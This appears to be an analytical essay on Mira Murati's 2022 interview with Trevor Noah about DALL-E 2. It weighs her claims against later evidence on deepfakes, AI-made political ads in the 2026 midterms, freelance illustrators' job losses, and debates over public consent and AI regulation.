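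OpenAI set stricter rules for video. When it released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it said it was taking measures to block depictions of public figures unless they had joined through "Cameo", a feature that lets people decide who may use their likeness. Talent agencies still objected to the use of people's likenesses without consent or payment, and videos of dead celebrities such as Robin Williams outraged their families.

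Noah, by then Microsoft's "chief questions officer", was among the critics. Microsoft was a large shareholder in OpenAI. He told GeekWire that such apps could prove "disastrous" if they kept using people's likenesses without permission, and said the United States should quickly catch up with Denmark, which had proposed giving people ownership of their digital likeness. In 2022 he had asked Murati about pictures that deceive the public. Now he was talking about the rights of the person shown, which a video can violate even if everyone knows it is fake.

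OpenAI's current image systems use more layers of checking than Murati described. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), classifiers check the written request before generation starts, others check any pictures the user supplies, and OpenAI then analyses the finished image before showing it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the newer model as having the same basic safeguards, with some additions. Checking finished images improves on filtering prompts alone, because a harmless-looking request can still produce a picture that breaks the rules.

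### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 American midterm campaign produced fake scenes of politicians on a large scale. Franz and Ridout (2026) published their count in early October in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. By mid-October, another estimate put spending at $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quoted the *New York Times*. Republican campaigns and their allies had made more than 80 per cent of the ads. Some showed opponents in invented scenes with polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

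Noah had imagined an individual typing a scandal into a program, but in the 2026 midterms, campaigns and political committees paid for the fakes and broadcast them as advertising. Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, that some were more obviously fake than others. State laws had not ensured that viewers were told. More than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos in one review carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there was no federal rule on AI in political ads, and that the effect on voters was still unknown in late October.

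Noah was right to expect fake pictures of politicians, as the ads show, but the spending figures don't measure how many people believed the ads. They also don't count politicians who dismissed genuine footage as fake, so they aren't evidence about the liar's dividend. Better disclosure would help viewers tell what is real but might not fully protect candidates, because in the study that PsyPost described, deepfakes hurt politicians even among viewers who recognized them. Damage that fades within a week can still matter if the ad runs a few days before the vote.

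## AI as a tool, jobs and the public's say

Noah asked Murati about work twice, but her first answer hardly touched on jobs. In the version Prompt Hunt Newsletter printed, she called AI systems tools and then went straight to discussing the "human helpers" of ancient Greece.

Murati did not say which Greek stories she meant, but several fit. In Homer's *Iliad*, the lame smith-god Hephaestus has golden servants who support him as he walks, much like a tool that extends someone's ability. Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete, was enormously strong but had a weak spot at the ankle, which matches her warning about vulnerabilities. Aristotle helps her argument less, because he imagined tools that replace workers. In the *Politics*, he wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves.

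### One commission, two outcomes

DALL-E 2 could extend workers' abilities by helping them do a job better or faster, but it could also automate the job by letting clients get the result without hiring them.

Suppose a magazine pays an illustrator $300 for a picture to go with an article about insomnia. The illustrator tries 20 prompts in DALL-E 2 for about $2.60, shows the editor the most promising compositions and paints the one the editor likes, which saves a day of sketching. A month later, the editor types in 20 prompts and prints the best image. DALL-E 2 and its price haven't changed, but the illustrator has lost $300. The editor could still truthfully call DALL-E 2 an extension of their own creativity. Murati's description applies to whoever uses the tool, but it doesn't account for the person they would otherwise have paid.

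The month before Murati's interview, *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) warned that companies were starting to use generative AI for simple graphics instead of hiring designers. By January 2023, several online publications had tried using DALL-E or Midjourney to illustrate their articles, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023).

Extending people's abilities can also eliminate jobs. If clients want 1,000 pictures a week and each illustrator can finish five, there is work for 200 illustrators. If a tool lets each of them finish ten, there is work for 100, unless lower prices lead clients to order twice as many pictures.

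Some freelancers notice both effects at once. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a designer in the study, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 96 to 160 times as fast, and demand for logos is very unlikely to grow that much. This is one designer's estimate, and the faster logo may be worse, but he also said that many people were losing their jobs.

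### Murati's forecast

In his last question, Noah returned to the subject of work. Murati replied that current tools were extending people's abilities rather than "automating certain aspects of our jobs". She said future systems could automate "a lot of different jobs" and that, as in earlier revolutions, some jobs would disappear, new ones would appear, and some people would have to retrain. She ended by saying she was optimistic.

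She gave no dates or numbers and named no occupations, so most of this is hard to prove wrong. The exception is her surprisingly strong claim that the tools of 2022 did not automate even parts of jobs.

### Freelance work after the image generators

The best early evidence comes from online platforms where clients post jobs for freelancers. Researchers usually compare work that AI can do with work it can't, before and after a new system comes out. Suppose postings for image work fall from 100 a week to 80, while postings in the comparison group fall from 100 to 96. Image postings have then fallen by about 17 per cent relative to the comparison group, which the researchers attribute to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a general slump, but the estimate will be wrong if something else affects one group more at about the same time.

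In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 per cent relative to those for manual-intensive jobs after image generators arrived. Demand showed no sign of recovering, The Decoder reported. According to Marketplace, the data ran from July 2021 to July 2023, so they cover less than a year of open access to DALL-E 2. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out at around the same time, and the study can't show how much of the fall was due to OpenAI's system.

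Xiang Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers on Upwork and found a smaller effect. After the image generators came out, freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 17 per cent, because a fall in postings may mostly hurt newcomers who never got a first job. But according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, the freelancers with the highest past earnings lost more from generative AI, so it is harder to argue that only weak or routine work is at risk.

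A third team found no clear effect on image work in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023). They grouped jobs by the skills clients asked for, and suggested that the image generators of the time were not powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes the contradiction and takes it as a sign of how hard such effects are to measure. The choice of groups probably matters a lot, since a category that includes photo retouching and brand design will show a smaller effect than one made up of simple illustrations.

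Data from freelance platforms also overstate AI's effects on the rest of the economy. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that these platforms respond unusually quickly to new technology because they have high turnover and little regulation. An editor can stop posting commissions overnight but can't dismiss a staff designer as easily.

More recent evidence covers a wider group of artists but relies on what they say about their own careers. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Most strongly opposed using generative AI, and they reported overwhelmingly negative effects at work, including fewer job opportunities and more stress. Some felt pressure from clients, bosses or colleagues to use AI, whereas Murati's description of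 AI as a tool assumes that workers choose whether to use it. Artists who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of how the harm happens than of how common it is.

There is also some evidence of new work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same type of work and the same month. AI-related postings also combined slightly more tasks. Both companies benefit from favourable findings, and the comparison leaves out jobs that clients no longer post. In a more independent study, Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in the fields most exposed to ChatGPT, mainly writing and coding, were more complex and better paid. Neither result shows that the people who lost the simple jobs got the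 complex ones.

Some buyers will still pay for pictures made by hand. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes how one online community of buyers and illustrators handles suspicions that an artist secretly used AI. Artists can show sketches, work in progress or a live demonstration as proof that they did the work themselves. This protects a market for human artists, but it gives them a task they didn't have before 2022.

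Murati's claim that current tools did not automate even parts of jobs was therefore probably wrong for freelance illustration within months, and perhaps already wrong when she made it. Her prediction that later systems might automate many jobs looks much better. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Because an agent has to deliver the whole project, this score measures automation much more directly than DALL-E 2's ability to make single pictures did. It does not measure job losses, and clients would still have to identify the 59 per cent of projects that fall short.

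### The Dartmouth remark

Murati returned to the subject on 8 June 2024 at Dartmouth's engineering school, where she spoke to about 200 people. During a discussion of the entertainment industry, she said that some creative jobs "maybe will go away", but "maybe they shouldn't have been there ...". Lake (2024) reported the remark in *AI could kill creative jobs*, a Fortune article that placed it in the context of the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. Golec (2024) left it out of *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, the school's own account of the event.

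Lake's article, like much of the coverage, left out the end of Murati's sentence, where she added the condition "if the content that comes out of it is not very high quality". She also said that she was not an economist, that jobs would be both lost and gained, and that nobody yet really understood the effect, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO* (2024) noted. She repeated the argument she had made to Noah. "It's a tool, right?" she said of AI, according to Dixit's *Some creative jobs may go away* (2024), adding that people would collaborate with it and become more creative.

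Without the condition, she seems to dismiss creative workers in general, but the full sentence is still open to criticism. In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a column for Dartmouth's student newspaper, Will Elliott quoted the condition and objected that she had confused how well people do a job with whether the job should exist. He also found it galling that someone whose models had learned from creative workers should question their jobs. PetaPixel quoted a different objection from the writer Giovanni Colantonio, who said that people who use these systems "literally aren't creating" because the machine does it for them.

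Colantonio's objection is too broad. It applies to someone who types one prompt and accepts the result, but not to an illustrator who tries 20 compositions and then paints. Elliott's first point is stronger, and a practical reason also supports it. Many illustrators live on unremarkable work, such as simple logos and stock pictures, while they learn to do better work. If that income disappears, some of the high-quality work that Murati values may never get made. Her remark has also lasted longer than her caveats, although TechRadar's *Some creative jobs maybe will go away* included the condition when it made the remark a quote of the day in 2026.

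In 2022, Murati only predicted that some jobs would disappear. She later suggested at Dartmouth that some of them might deserve to disappear. That is a value judgement, and she had told Noah that technologists alone should not settle such questions.

### Who gets to decide

Murati told Noah that society "can and should shape" the technology, and that the big questions "shouldn't even be in the hands of technologists alone", although OpenAI did employ philosophers and ethicists. She did not explain how society would shape it. A company could tell people what a system does, or learn from how they use it and change the system accordingly. People outside the company could also have the power to refuse something or set conditions, and the company would have to comply. A legislature has that power, and so would an artist with a veto over the use of her pictures in training.

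OpenAI's staged release of DALL-E 2 informed people and let the company learn from them. By late September 2022, over 100,000 users were sharing pictures and feedback in the company's online community, according to OpenAI. Artists' comments inspired outpainting, and attempts at misuse led to stronger filters. But OpenAI alone decided whom to admit, which requests to grant and when to open the system to everyone. Feedback came from people who had chosen to sign up, so an illustrator who wanted nothing to do with DALL-E 2 had no comparable way to influence it.

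There is a serious case for releasing a system this way. Developers can't foresee everything users will try, and a mistake does less damage with 200 users than with a million. People also understand a technology better after trying it than after reading a company's description. Murati said at Dartmouth that ChatGPT's most significant effect may have been to give people an intuitive sense of what AI can do and of its risks. If OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 in the laboratory, the public would have known less about it and had no more say over it.

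The objection is that companies release these systems before the public has consented. By the time Noah's viewers heard that society should shape DALL-E 2, OpenAI had already trained it on people's pictures, sold access to it and given users the right to sell what they made. Later feedback could improve a filter but not bring back an illustrator's lost commissions. Release is also an uneven way to inform people, because the company explaining the product is selling it. Elliott quoted Murati as saying "Everything. So just try it" at Dartmouth, in reply to people who ask what the technology is good for.

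This objection is strongest for artists, since OpenAI could have asked them, or at least let them opt out, before training began. It is weaker for the public as a whole, because in 2022 no body in the United States could have approved an image generator on the public's behalf. That is a reason to create one rather than to treat sign-ups as approval. A staged release would make a regulator's work easier, since the regulator could require permission before each expansion, from 200 users to a thousand a week to a million.

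### Fear, fun and missing context

The interview itself informed many of Noah's viewers about the technology. Noah said other people fear that "the world is going to end because of this technology", while he found it "very fun". He still asked hard questions. Three of his five main questions were about jobs, deception or the loss of purpose, and he asked the hardest one last.

The printed transcript contains nothing about the price of DALL-E, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of thinking about as well as a person. The newsletter may have cut some of these topics. If the broadcast also left them out, viewers heard about an enjoyable picture tool but not that its maker was a business with a much larger goal.

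The omission of AGI affects the argument about jobs most. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Murati told Noah that "it could be" that future systems automate many jobs, but her employer planned to build such systems. She was open about this a year later in *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023), where she said that OpenAI's goal was AGI and that it had been talking about this for two years.

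John Oliver took a different approach in August 2022, with a segment mostly about how absurd the pictures were. He had no executive to question and could simply play with the system. USA Art News reported that his staff had found 493 AI images of him on Midjourney's server, compared with three of Noah, and that after two users invented a story in which Oliver marries a cabbage, he held the wedding in the studio with Steve Buscemi officiating.

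Jon Stewart returned to *The Daily Show* in 2024 and devoted a segment to AI taking people's jobs. His guest was Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. According to Quartz, he said Apple had stopped him from covering either subject on his previous programme. The segment mocked executives who promise that AI will cure diseases while their companies prepare to sell it as a way to save on staff. iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip* reports that it drew a million views in less than half a day. In one clip Stewart played, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called such systems "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Murati also called AI a tool but meant nearly the opposite, so the word doesn't settle whether AI replaces workers.

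### Regulators and humans in the loop

Murati was soon more specific about who besides technologists should be involved. In early 2023 she said it was "not too early" for regulators to step in, according to D'Orsi, who credits the remark to Reuters. That October she told Robison and Lev-Ram that AI would need a regulatory framework before it could run inside infrastructure such as the electricity grid. She said rules should also cover models with dangerous capabilities, for which she thought nuclear weapons were the closest comparison. She called the chance that AI ends civilization "small" but worth taking seriously, and warned that competition could cause "a race to the bottom on safety". At Dartmouth, she supported regulation of advanced systems where the potential harm is high, and said that OpenAI shared responsibility for misuse with government, the media and others.

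By June 2026, Murati was running her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, and gave an interview to Emily Chang at a Bloomberg conference. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, called it her first major public appearance in 18 months. Murati said people pay a lot of attention to the character of AI leaders and too little to institutions, transparency and "checks and balances", which matter because even well-meaning people make mistakes. But she was unenthusiastic about having an authority certify systems as safe. In the transcript published as CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), she preferred to give people the information and tools to judge for themselves.

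Individual judgement works for someone choosing an AI assistant, but it does little for an illustrator whose clients have chosen an image generator or a politician shown in a fake picture, because other people make the decisions that hurt them. Those cases need the checks and balances that Murati also asked for, but she did not say who should have the power to enforce them.

Murati's argument about tools had also changed. In 2022 she had presented being a tool as a fact about AI, but four years later she described it as a design choice that takes deliberate work and that she thought the industry had neglected. She contrasted a fast, "very autonomous" way of developing AI with her company's approach, which treats AI systems as "tools for thought". She compared such tools to modern numerals, which let a child do sums that would be miserable in Roman ones. She wanted to keep humans in the loop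 "for as long as we can" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*), and compared the arrangement to a tandem bike.

Her company, Thinking Machines, set out the same position a month later in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026). The company argues that AI should work with people, "not in their stead", because much of what workers know is local and constantly changing, and no central system can collect it all. But it makes an exception: "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do." The exception is reasonable for any single task, but it leaves fewer jobs protected each time the machines improve.
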